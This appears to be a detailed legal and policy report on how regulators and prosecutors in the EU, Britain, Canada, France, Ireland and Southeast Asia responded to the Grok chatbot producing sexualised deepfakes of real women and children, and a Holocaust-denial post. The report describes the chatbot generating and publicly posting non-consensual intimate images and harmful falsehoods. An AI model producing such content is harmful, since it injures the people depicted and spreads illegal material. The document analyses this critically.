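It isn't yet clear which safeguards are adequate, and the answer will decide most cases about general tools. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate technical safeguards. Parliament's March version would have exempted systems with "effective" safety measures, while the May agreement referred to "reasonable" ones. The change probably helps companies, because a court can find a measure reasonable even if it sometimes fails.

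A chatbot can't verify whether a woman has explicitly agreed to a particular picture, so the only dependable approach for a general tool is to refuse to make intimate pictures of any identifiable person, even when users say the pictures are of themselves. This is a real loss for a few people, such as adult performers who want to edit their own work, but they can use other software.

If the ban had applied at New Year, xAI would have struggled to defend its safeguards as reasonable, at least for the more explicit material. Its position is stronger today, because it says that it checks every request and every finished picture, and most of the public tests that exposed failures date from January to March. A regulator would need to run new tests, preferably on the app, and put the same requests to rival chatbots, as Reuters did, to see how much protection is feasible.

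Even then, the ban would probably not cover ordinary bikini pictures, which the Take It Down Act doesn't cover either. The ban is best suited to the graphic material from Grok's website and app, and the DSA is a better fit for the swimwear pictures in public replies on X.

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is slightly above the DSA's limit. From the same day, companies whose image generators were already on the market must add a machine-readable mark to the generators' output, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. These marks may help other platforms recognise a fake from Grok, but ordinary viewers can't use them to tell that the picture is false.

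Enforcement is patchy so far. The Commission's AI Office shares it with national authorities, which each country must appoint. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

### Did Europe need another law?

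Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. The DSA already required X to consider these risks, and X could have faced consequences under it for ignoring them. A new ban also lets politicians show that they have acted while the harder case remains unresolved. If the Commission can't finish that case, companies have little reason to fear a second set of rules from the same institution.

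But enforcing the DSA would have left a gap, because its duty to assess risks applies only to the largest platforms and search engines. It doesn't cover small undressing apps, and it covers Grok mainly through X. Someone who uses the Grok app and keeps the picture private creates no obvious risk on X. The AI Act ban applies to the tool itself, whatever its size and wherever the picture ends up. It also lets a regulator act against missing safeguards without first having to establish what a company should have included in a report.

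In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, Michael McNamara, an Irish member who helped steer the law through Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". That is accurate for dedicated apps, but for general tools like Grok it is closer to a duty to take reasonable care, so enforcing it will need the same patient collection of evidence as a DSA case. Europe had good reason to pass the ban, but it can't replace a decision on what X did in January, when the ban did not yet apply.

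American pressure makes that decision more awkward. On 24 September the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's challenge to the €120 million fine at the EU's General Court. A senior department official accused the Commission of trying to control "American engines of innovation". A Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens and that the Commission had plenty of evidence (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The court's ruling could affect the Grok case even though the facts are different, because the Justice Department also argues that the Commission has no authority over American companies that aren't present in the EU.

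The pressure has not stopped the Commission from acting against large American companies, since it announced its findings against Meta ten weeks later. The pressure may still have made officials more careful with Musk's companies, but outsiders can't tell, because at the Commission's usual pace a Grok case would have produced no findings by now anyway.

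## When is such an image a crime, and who is being investigated?

Sharing a fake nude of a real person without consent is now a crime in Britain, Canada, France and Ireland, but sharing a fake bikini picture may not be, because each country defines these images differently. The largest criminal case against Musk's companies is in Paris, where prosecutors asked judges in May 2026 to place Musk, three companies and X's former chief executive under formal investigation. Irish police had 244 investigations of images from Grok by March.

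### Bikinis, transparent clothes and bruises

Laws written to address nudity, such as the American Take It Down Act, do not cover ordinary bikini pictures. They are also poorly suited to images in which users had Grok put women in see-through clothes or add blood and bruises.

The law in England and Wales is broader. Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, a picture is intimate if it shows someone using the toilet, doing something a reasonable person would consider sexual, or with their genitals, buttocks or breasts exposed. Those body parts count as exposed even when visible through transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. They also count if the area obscured is no larger than underwear would typically cover. The Act doesn't mention swimwear, but prosecutors could argue that a picture of someone in a small bikini qualifies.

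Sharing an intimate picture of someone without consent, real or fake, has been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024. Making a fake one was not yet a crime during the surge, because ministers had not brought into force the offence that Parliament created in June 2025 in the Data (Use and Access) Act. On 12 January the government promised to do so within the week, and the offence took effect in February. It applies to anyone who intentionally creates a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, unless they reasonably believed the adult had consented. A companion offence covers asking for one. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person wanted to humiliate the adult or meant to share the picture. Neither offence applies to conduct before it took effect, so prosecutors can't use them against people who made pictures at New Year.

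The government also said in January that it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to ban nudification tools. The planned ban targeted companies that supply tools designed to make nonconsensual intimate images, a description that fits dedicated undressing apps much better than Grok. The bill became law on 29 April, but a new offence can take effect months after Parliament passes it, as the offence of creating such images did.

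Until this summer, Canada's offence of distributing intimate images didn't cover sexual deepfakes, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), a guide to the new law. The first version of that law, Bill C-16, covered only pictures of people who were nude, exposing their sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity. Narcity's *MPs amend bill to include 'nearly nude' deepfakes* reports that experts warned many of Grok's pictures, such as those of women in see-through bikinis, might not qualify.

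A House of Commons committee therefore added "nearly nude" images, as the Conservative MP Andrew Lawton had proposed. Rhéal Fortin of the Bloc Québécois objected that the term was too vague. His concern is fair because people need to know what the criminal law forbids, and the courts will have to decide how little clothing counts as "nearly nude". British Columbia's civil law on intimate images uses the same words, which will give the courts some guidance.

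The committee rejected a wider amendment from Leah Gazan of the New Democratic Party that would have covered sexualised or humiliating pictures that stop short of full nudity, such as pictures of women in transparent swimsuits or covered in blood or bruises. The term "nearly nude" probably covers some of the swimsuit pictures, but a fake picture of a woman fully dressed and beaten remains outside the offence. Someone who keeps posting such pictures might still be guilty of criminal harassment. The same law made harassment easier to prove, because prosecutors no longer have to show that the victim feared for her safety, only that a reasonable person in her position would have.

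The bill became law on 18 June 2026, and the deepfake offence took effect on 18 July. It covers distributing an image or threatening to, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison, up from five. The *Protecting Victims Act* (Government of Canada, 2026) requires prosecutors to show that someone would be likely to mistake the fake for a real recording of the person. Copies of an image can easily be shared without the original thread, so it would be a poor defence to argue that nobody could mistake the image for real because Grok had posted it directly beneath the request.

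For real recordings, prosecutors must also prove that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. This requirement doesn't apply to AI images, so a user can't defend himself by pointing out that the woman had posted the original photograph publicly.

| | England and Wales | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Nude | Intimate | Intimate |
| Underwear | Intimate | Probably intimate, as "nearly nude" |
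| Transparent swimwear | Intimate if breasts, buttocks or genitals show through | Probably intimate |
| Ordinary bikini | Arguable | Arguable |
| Clothed but bruised or bloodied | Not intimate unless also sexual | Not intimate unless also sexual |
| Sharing a fake intimate image of an adult | A crime since January 2024 | A crime since July 2026 |
| Making one and keeping it | A crime since February 2026 | Not covered by this offence |

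Lawton also persuaded the committee to back a 48-hour deadline for taking images down, although a government expert told MPs it was unclear whether this would speed up removals. The official summary of the final Act doesn't mention the deadline.

Separate laws cover sexual pictures of children. In England and Wales, a jury decides whether the picture is "indecent", which doesn't require nudity. Canadian law on pictures is generally narrower. It covers those that show explicit sexual activity, or whose dominant characteristic is the depiction of a child's sexual organs for a sexual purpose. A user who had Grok put a girl in a bikini might therefore be convicted in England but not in Canada.

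### Users, companies and executives

The user is usually the easiest person to prosecute, because most of these crimes depend on what someone knew or intended. He picked the woman and asked for the picture, and if he asked in a public thread, he had good reason to expect that Grok would post it there. But he is often hard to find, because many accounts are anonymous and he may live in a different country from the woman.

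Prosecuting a company is harder because Grok made each picture automatically, and probably nobody at xAI saw most of them. Prosecutors can argue instead that the company knew what people were doing for 17 days before it announced a ban on undressing edits. This could support a French charge of complicity, which covers anyone who knowingly helps another person commit a crime.

The French offence for sexual deepfakes may not require a complicity argument, because it punishes distribution and the Grok account posted the pictures itself. The offence refers to content "of a sexual nature" rather than particular body parts, so it could cover some bikini pictures that other countries' laws do not.

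Executives are the hardest to convict, because prosecutors must connect each of them personally with the crime. Linda Yaccarino was X's chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025, so it would be hard to blame her for the surge. But she was in charge when the Grok account gained image editing and when 404 Media reported that people were using it to undress women. Musk advertised the "Edit image" button and posted a bikini picture of himself. Neither proves that he knew what was happening to other people's photographs, but by 3 January he was publicly warning users about illegal content.

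### The French investigation

The French case began a year before the scandal and originally concerned X's algorithm. Prosecutors received two complaints on 12 January 2025. One came from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament in President Emmanuel Macron's party, who complained that opinions on X had become less varied and that Musk had personally intervened. The other came from a cybersecurity director in the French civil service, according to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026). Prosecutors handed the investigation to the gendarmerie, a national police force, that July. X refused to give investigators its recommendation algorithm or live data on all users' posts.

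The case grew in November 2025, after Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. Grok later wrote that its post was wrong.

On 2 January 2026 government ministers reported Grok's sexual images to prosecutors, calling them "manifestly illegal". Bothorel and another member of parliament, Arthur Delaporte, contacted prosecutors the same day. The prosecutors added the images to their existing investigation and said the offence carried up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

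Gendarmes searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, with officers from Europol, the EU's police agency, present. DDG, a French law firm, says they were looking for data on content moderation and ranking algorithms, material about Grok, and internal documents on how the company made decisions. The prosecutor's office, Parquet de Paris (2026), announced the same day that it had summoned Musk and Yaccarino to voluntary interviews on 20 April and X employees to appear as witnesses that week. The office described its approach as "constructive" and said the executives could explain how they planned to comply with French law.

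X called the search "staged" and the allegations "baseless", and said it "categorically denies any wrongdoing". Musk called the search a "political attack".

In March the prosecutors reported a new suspicion to the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. They suggested someone might have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before SpaceX, which had just taken over both companies, sold shares to the public. They noted that the sale was planned for June and that X was "clearly losing momentum", according to Petrequin (2026), in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*.

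The suspicion that the scandal was planned to raise a share price is much weaker than the case over the images themselves. Musk did help set off the surge with his own posts, and his companies wanted more users. But promoting a feature is very different from planning a scandal, and nothing the prosecutors have made public shows such a plan. The scandal also led to investigations in many countries and blocks in several, which would normally worry investors.

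The Justice Department refused to help the French investigation. Petrequin, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it sent a two-page letter accusing France of using its criminal courts to regulate an American business. Musk welcomed the refusal. The refusal could seriously damage the case because many of the relevant records and people are probably in the United States, which makes the documents seized in Paris more important.

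Neither Musk nor Yaccarino came on 20 April. They did not have to attend, as Bernama's *France opens judicial probe into Musk and X after interview no-show* (2026) notes, and prosecutors said their absence would not stop the investigation.

On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains put investigating judges in charge. In a statement the next day, Parquet de Paris listed the suspected offences, including:

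- complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children
- distributing sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented
- denying crimes against humanity, with Grok's help
- manipulating an automated data system and fraudulently extracting data from it
- collecting personal data illegally and failing to keep it secure
- violating the secrecy of electronic messages

The offences involving personal data and private messages were new since February. The statement didn't explain what X was alleged to have done with either, so it isn't clear whether these offences relate to Grok's images.

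The prosecutors also asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp., xAI and their holding company under formal investigation. A judge can do this only if there is serious or consistent evidence that a suspect took part in a crime. It isn't a finding of guilt, and the judges can still drop the case instead of sending it to trial. If Musk ignores another summons, they can issue a warrant that has the same legal effect as placing him under formal investigation. In May the prosecutors had only made the request, although some reports said that France had already opened formal proceedings against him.

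*Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who runs the cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk's formal investigation in a book due out on 2 September. This suggests the judges had not yet agreed when she finished it. The book may help Musk's lawyers, who can say that a prosecutor shouldn't campaign publicly against a suspect in an open case.

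### Is the French case political?

X and Musk have called the investigation politically motivated since July 2025, long before Grok's undressing pictures drew wide attention. They have some basis for this. A politician from the president's party made one of the original complaints, and how an algorithm ranks political posts is a sensitive matter for prosecutors to investigate. French authorities also wanted researchers to examine X's algorithm, and X says those researchers were biased.

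The argument is much less convincing for the sexual images. Anyone on X could see them, and whether a picture undresses a woman without her consent has little to do with her politics or Musk's. The Paris cybercrime section has also pursued companies with no connection to him. It led the investigation in which police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, in 2024. He received preliminary charges over alleged crimes on the app, including the spread of CSAM. Prosecutors opened another investigation, into TikTok, in 2025.

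But putting everything into one case has made X's defence easier. A ruling on the deepfakes alone would have been simpler to explain and harder for the US Justice Department to dismiss as an attempt to regulate speech.

### Irish police and the prosecution of users

Irish police said on 14 January that they had 200 investigations into images generated by Grok. By 3 March they had 244, about half of which concerned child sexual abuse material. Some January reports described all 200 as investigations of child abuse images, which is hard to reconcile with the later breakdown. The national cybercrime bureau was also investigating Grok.

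Ireland was fairly well prepared for this kind of abuse. Sharing an intimate image without consent has been a crime there since 2021, and the definition includes pictures that only purport to show someone's body, as well as pictures of underwear covering it. Police can also use laws against harassment and against sexual images of children. An investigation may end without a charge, so the 244 investigations can't be counted as prosecutions.

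At least one Grok user, the South Carolina man whom xAI later sued, has faced criminal charges. In the San José class action, xAI has also mentioned related criminal proceedings, though these may concern the same man.

Police can't prosecute everyone who asked Grok for such a picture, but they could start with the people who asked most often. In the Delft sample, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, though police would need X's help to find even those nine.

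## Did Grok break privacy law?

Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found on 11 June 2026 that X Corp. and xAI had both broken the country's federal privacy law for businesses by letting people make sexualised deepfakes with Grok. He can't fine the companies or order them to change. Regulators in Ireland and Britain can do both. They opened investigations in February, but neither had announced findings by early December.

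### Why an altered photograph is personal data

Canada's Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) defines personal information as information about an identifiable individual. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version define "personal data" in much the same way. A photograph that shows someone's face easily meets these definitions.

An organisation needs a legal justification for each thing it does with personal information. When a user gives Grok a woman's photograph, the company running Grok collects information about her. The company uses that information when Grok alters the photograph, and discloses it when Grok posts the result. Collection and use happen even if the user never shows the picture to anyone, so a company can break the law without publishing anything.

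The Commissioner found that a deepfake that appears to be about a particular person is that person's information, even if it depicts something false, such as a body that isn't theirs. The GDPR supports this reading, since it requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. Those rules would make little sense if the law didn't cover false information.

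The definition also doesn't depend on how much skin a picture shows. An edit that puts a woman in a bikini, removes her hijab or adds bruises uses her photograph just as a nude edit does. But the law doesn't cover a woman Grok invented from a written description, because she isn't an identifiable person.

Despite this broad definition, neither PIPEDA nor the GDPR requires the explicit consent of everyone in a photograph for every edit. Such a rule would stop people from using Grok to brighten a wedding picture or mock a politician. Under PIPEDA, the kind of consent required depends on how sensitive the information is and what the person would reasonably expect. The GDPR accepts several justifications besides consent, including an organisation's legitimate interests where the person's own interests don't outweigh them. A fake sexual image of a stranger is among the hardest edits to justify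 under either law.

### What the Canadian Commissioner found

Privacy Commissioner Dufresne was already investigating X Corp. when the scandal broke. On 15 January he widened that investigation and opened another into xAI (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X*, 2026).

Both companies are American, so he first had to establish that Canadian law applied to them. X Corp. had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada in April 2025, xAI had about 1.3 million in February 2026, and both earned money there. He took no position on how many sexualised images Grok had made, but concluded that they were on the companies' services, which the companies had not denied. X Corp. told him that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing nonconsensual intimate images or CSAM after reports from users in Canada. Because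 this figure counts only posts that were reported and removed, it is a poor measure of how many Canadians Grok made sexualised images of.

The Commissioner found that the companies had broken two PIPEDA principles on consent. Principle 4.3 requires a person's knowledge and consent, and Principle 4.3.4 requires organisations to consider how sensitive the information is. His guidelines generally call for express consent if the information is sensitive, the person wouldn't expect the use, or it creates a real risk of significant harm. He found that sexualised deepfakes met all three conditions, and the companies acknowledged that they had no process for getting consent.

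The companies said that they weren't responsible for obtaining consent because the user who typed the request was the one collecting and using the information, and did so for "personal" and "artistic" purposes. PIPEDA has exemptions for both. But the Commissioner pointed out that xAI states in its own privacy policy that it collects the pictures users supply and the output Grok generates, in order to run its service. Both companies had also developed and hosted the tool as part of a business. His answer is convincing, because a commercial service is still commercial when people use it for private amusement. Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, concludes that developers may remain accountable when people misuse their systems in foreseeable ways.

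The companies also breached subsection 5(3), which allows organisations to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Dufresne weighed four factors: how sensitive the information was, whether the companies had a genuine business need, whether they could have met it in a less intrusive way, and whether the benefits justified the loss of privacy. He accepted that the companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image editor, but not in offering one that allowed nonconsensual sexualised deepfakes.

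He also found that the companies could have built in strong safeguards before launch at a comparable cost. He gave no figures for this, so it is the least developed part of his reasoning. However, three rival chatbots refused every request in the Reuters test, which suggests that better safeguards were feasible. He accepted that checking the consent of everyone in a picture might be impractical on a service like X. But he said the companies had created that difficulty by releasing the tool, so they should have stopped Grok from making such pictures at all.

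X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of Aurora, Grok's earlier image model, but didn't update the assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the new model came out. In the update, X Corp. claimed that what happened in December "evidences the effectiveness" of its incident response procedure. The Commissioner rejected this claim because the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce their main technical measures.

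xAI gave him a fuller account of those measures than X had given the public. It said it had blocked sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people on the Grok account on 8 January, and in every other version of Grok, including the separate website and app, on 14 January. The earlier date would help explain why AI Forensics found so few revealing images on 13 and 14 January. But CBS reporters were still able to undress people with the app on 26 January, so the block there plainly didn't work reliably.

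X Corp. also said the changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. Dufresne replied that the baseline for this reduction was unclear.

### What the companies accepted

The Commissioner made five recommendations.

| Recommendation | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine everywhere until the companies can show that their safeguards are sufficient | Immediately | Refused |
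| Set up a formal process for anticipating and reducing privacy risks in new products | Six months | Accepted, though the companies said they already had one |
| Have an independent auditor check the safeguards and report statistics on how well they work | Every year until the problem is resolved | Accepted |
| Show that they regularly look for deepfakes that have got past the safeguards | Six months | Accepted |
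| Report progress on clearer warnings to users and better risk assessments | Three months | Accepted |

The companies also promised quarterly reports with evidence. If they received the findings on the day he published them, the six-month deadlines fall on 11 December 2026.

The companies argued that a suspension wasn't warranted because they had added new safeguards. xAI said Grok had become better at recognising requests to remove or alter clothing, and at detecting minors in pictures. It also cited the March paywall on Grok Imagine, though free users could still generate a limited amount of content in the chat tab of the website and app. Dufresne called the changes encouraging but said the companies hadn't shown that the safeguards worked. He therefore recorded the complaint as well founded and unresolved.

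The companies refused the only recommendation that would have stopped the pictures immediately, and Canada's Privacy Commissioner couldn't make them accept it. His office's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) confirms that current law gives him no power to issue orders. He can ask the Federal Court to order a company to change its practices, but the court would consider the matter afresh. His office took Facebook to that court in 2020, lost in 2023, and won on appeal in 2024. After that experience, he may have thought it reasonable to accept four promises and continuing evidence.

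*Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* (Dufresne, 2026) called for the power to issue binding orders and impose fines, and for a legal duty to assess high-risk projects in advance. The government has promised to modernise the privacy law. Bill C-16 deals with distribution and doesn't include these measures.

### The Irish inquiry

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises X for the whole EU because X's European company, X Internet Unlimited Company, is based there. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced on 17 February that it was investigating both the creation of sexualised images with Grok and their publication on X. It named four articles of the GDPR:

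- **Article 5** requires organisations to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and openly, for limited purposes, and to keep it accurate and secure.
- **Article 6** requires one of six legal grounds for using the data, such as consent or legitimate interests.
- **Article 25** requires organisations to build data protection into a product's design and default settings.
- **Article 35** requires them to assess the risks before they begin anything likely to put people's rights at high risk.

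Article 25 fits the Grok account's public replies particularly well. It says default settings must not expose someone's data to an unlimited audience without that person's involvement, and the account publicly posted altered photographs without involving the people in them. X may have breached Article 35 if its Irish company relied on the same late assessment that X Corp. showed the Canadian Commissioner, though the Irish company may have made its own.

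X will probably argue again that the user is responsible. The GDPR puts most of its duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, and more than one party can be one. In December 2025 the EU's highest court ruled against Russmedia, a Romanian classified-advertising site, over an advertisement in which an anonymous advertiser used a woman's photographs and falsely claimed she offered sexual services. The court held that the site was a controller alongside the advertiser, and that the EU's platform immunity didn't excuse it from its GDPR duties. X had a larger part in Grok's pictures than Russmedia had in that advertisement, so the ruling makes X's argument much harder to defend.

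The inquiry names only X's Irish company and covers Grok "within the X platform", so it appears to leave out Grok's separate website and app, where the most explicit images came from.

The case over Grok's sexualised images is easy to confuse with others. The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) counted five active large-scale Irish investigations of X in February. One of them, announced by the Data Protection Commission (2025), concerns the use of public posts to train Grok.

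### The British investigations

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), contacted X and xAI in the first week of January. On 3 February the ICO (2026) opened formal investigations of X's Irish company and of xAI. It is examining how the companies used people's data to make intimate images, and whether they built adequate safeguards into Grok. Because the ICO named xAI and referred to "the Grok services" in general, its investigations should cover the website and app more easily than the Irish inquiry can.

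The ICO said in February that it hadn't decided whether there was enough evidence of a breach. If it finds enough, it must consider the companies' response before making a final decision.

| | Canada | Ireland | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | X Corp. and xAI | X's Irish company | X's Irish company and xAI |
| Position in early December 2026 | Both broke the law; complaint unresolved when the findings came out | No findings announced | No findings announced |
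| Highest possible fine | None | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Can the regulator order changes? | Only by going to court | Yes | Yes |

Those maximum fines apply to breaches of basic principles, such as using data without a legal ground. The limit is half as high for poor design or a missing risk assessment. The size of a fine therefore depends most on whether X had any right to use these women's photographs in this way, which is also the hardest question for X.

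### Is this a better route than content regulation?

Unlike Ofcom, the ICO can investigate how xAI made an image even if the result never left the standalone app. It also doesn't have to decide whether a bikini picture is "intimate". The law firm Macfarlanes calls the ICO's investigation "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path" in *X marks the spot*.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is investigating Grok, and its inquiries can take years. It finished four large-scale inquiries in 2025. Other EU regulators can object to its draft decisions, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a complaint against Microsoft in which the DPC had to revise a draft because of such objections. Its inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China began in September 2021 and ended in April 2025 with a €530 million fine. At the same pace, the Grok inquiry would end in late 2029.

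Collecting the money takes even longer. By September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines since 2018 and received barely €20 million, less than half of 1%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, according to the DPC's *Fines*, and an appeal stops collection. By The Irish Times' count in February, companies had gone to court over 13 of 15 decisions. X, then called Twitter, did pay a €450,000 fine from 2020, but a company has much less reason to fight a fine of that size.

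The DPC can get faster results by acting before a final decision. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed within days to suspend its use of some of them. In November 2026 X paused AI training on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about third parties, after the DPC asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). Both disputes were about training data, and the DPC hasn't announced a similar agreement on sexualised images. A promise to stop Grok from editing photographs of strangers would help people sooner than a fine in 2029.

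A fine would not compensate anyone Grok undressed either, since the money goes to the Irish government. The GDPR and its British counterpart let people claim compensation for distress in court without waiting for a regulator. Jess Asato has brought a related claim in London for misuse of private information. An official finding against X or xAI would help women with fewer resources mainly as evidence, because they could rely on the regulator's investigation instead of having to prove from the outside how Grok worked.

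## What did blocks and warnings in Asia achieve?

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok between 10 and 16 January 2026. By 1 February, all three had agreed to restore it after X or xAI promised better safeguards. The public knows those promises mainly from officials' summaries, and none of the three governments appears to have published test results. India instead threatened to remove X's legal immunity, and Japan asked for improvements under a law that carries no penalties. The blocks got the companies' attention quickly, but they were probably not the main reason for the restrictions X announced on 14 January.

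| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of block | 10 January to 1 February | 11 to 23 January | 16 to 21 January |
| Main law cited | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 |
| Form of the promise | A letter from X Corp. to the minister | Assurances from X at a meeting | Commitments from xAI to officials |
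| Checks | Ministry promised to verify the measures afterwards | Regulator relied on X's "initial confirmation" | Officials said they had checked the safeguards |

### Indonesia

An initial review by Indonesia's communications ministry had found that Grok lacked adequate controls to stop people making pornography from others' photographs, according to VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*. On Saturday 10 January the minister, Meutya Hafid, blocked access to Grok and told X to explain itself. Indonesia was the first country to block Grok. It was also X's third-largest market, with 25.2 million accounts in early 2025, according to *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia* (Ashri, 2026) in the newspaper Kompas.

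The ministry relied on Article 9 of a 2020 regulation. The article requires private online services to ensure that their systems don't contain, enable or spread prohibited content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026). Unlike Ofcom, the ministry doesn't need a court order to block a service. But the regulation also prohibits content that disturbs public order, so officials could use the same power against political speech.

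Some reports announced the end of Indonesia's block too early. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that all three countries had restored access. Around the same time, Hafid told members of parliament that Grok would remain blocked until the government was certain it complied (Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026)).

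On 1 February the ministry announced that it was restoring access "under strict supervision", a phrase quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). X Corp. had written to Hafid about stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and procedures for responding to incidents. This list, taken from the ministry's summary of the letter, is too general for an outsider to test. It is also unclear how much X had already done. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes an official describing "concrete plans", while VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reports that X said it had put the measures in place.

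The ministry promised to keep verifying the measures and to block Grok again if it found violations. This was stronger than relying on a promise alone, but Indonesians were to regain access before the checking was finished.

### Malaysia

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent the companies warning notices on 3 and 8 January that demanded technical safeguards and effective moderation. X Corp.'s replies, on 7 and 9 January, concentrated on how users could report bad content. The regulator concluded that this didn't address the risks in Grok's design and blocked Grok on 11 January, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). The MCMC cited Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which makes it a crime to send obscene content online.

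The objection was sound, because a reporting system can remove a picture only after Grok has made and posted it, and X had rejected reports from women in other countries.

On 13 January Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, called X's answers "pro forma" and said he was considering legal action (Bernama's *Obscene content* (2026)). The regulator appointed solicitors to begin "legal proceedings" but didn't explain what those would involve (The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot*).

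Fahmi met X's representatives on 21 January. The next day he told Parliament that people could no longer misuse Grok to make sexually explicit or obscene images, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). The regulator lifted the block on 23 January. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that the regulator relied on X's explanations and "initial confirmation", and promised continued monitoring.

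Fahmi's assurance soon looked doubtful, because CBS reporters could still use the Grok app to digitally undress people three days after Malaysia restored access. They did not test it in Malaysia, so X may have applied stricter limits there, but the regulator published no evidence that it had.

### The Philippines

The Philippine government announced its block hours after X announced its 14 January restrictions. Renato Paraiso, of the country's cybercrime centre, said X's pledge would not change the decision, according to Newswav's *PH plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes*. The telecommunications regulator ordered internet providers to block Grok, and they did so within a day.

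Philippine officials cited the Cybercrime Prevention Act and the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009, Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures* reports. But the country had already repealed the 2009 law and replaced it with a newer one on child sexual abuse, according to the government's *Implementing Rules and Regulations of Republic Act No. 11930* (2023). The mistake probably made little practical difference, since the newer law covers the same kind of abuse and the cybercrime law was still in force.

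xAI contacted the government almost immediately and asked for a meeting, GMA News reported. The technology department said it wanted "concrete, enforceable actions, not just assurances" (BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI*). Five days after blocking Grok, it lifted the block.

Official accounts differ on what xAI promised in return. The cybercrime centre said on Facebook that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation" (Lema, 2026, *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes*). Taken literally, this would have stopped Grok from editing any photograph. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) describes a narrower promise to disable features that could create deepfakes and to exclude pornography. The technology department's later statement mentioned only "tighter restrictions" on requests involving real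 people.

The department said its decision followed a technical assessment by several agencies, but also that it was based on information from xAI. Paraiso said officials had checked xAI's safeguards and were satisfied with them. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports both statements but doesn't describe what the officials tested. The cybercrime centre announced that it would restore access before it had settled the formal terms with xAI.

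### What did the blocks cover?

Internet providers usually block a service by refusing to connect customers to its addresses. This works fairly well for a separate website or app such as Grok's, but the Grok account and chat window inside X share X's addresses and encrypted connections. Providers can't easily block them without blocking X as well, so a government generally needs X to switch them off.

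Hafid didn't say which versions of Grok the Indonesian order covered. Kompas journalists found at 7 a.m. on 12 January that Grok still answered questions on its website and on X, though only paying X subscribers could freely make and edit images. Ashri suggests that the block was still taking effect and that some people were using VPNs. Some Indonesian X users also complained of broken direct messages and trouble posting comments after the announcement, but Ashri doesn't establish that the block caused this.

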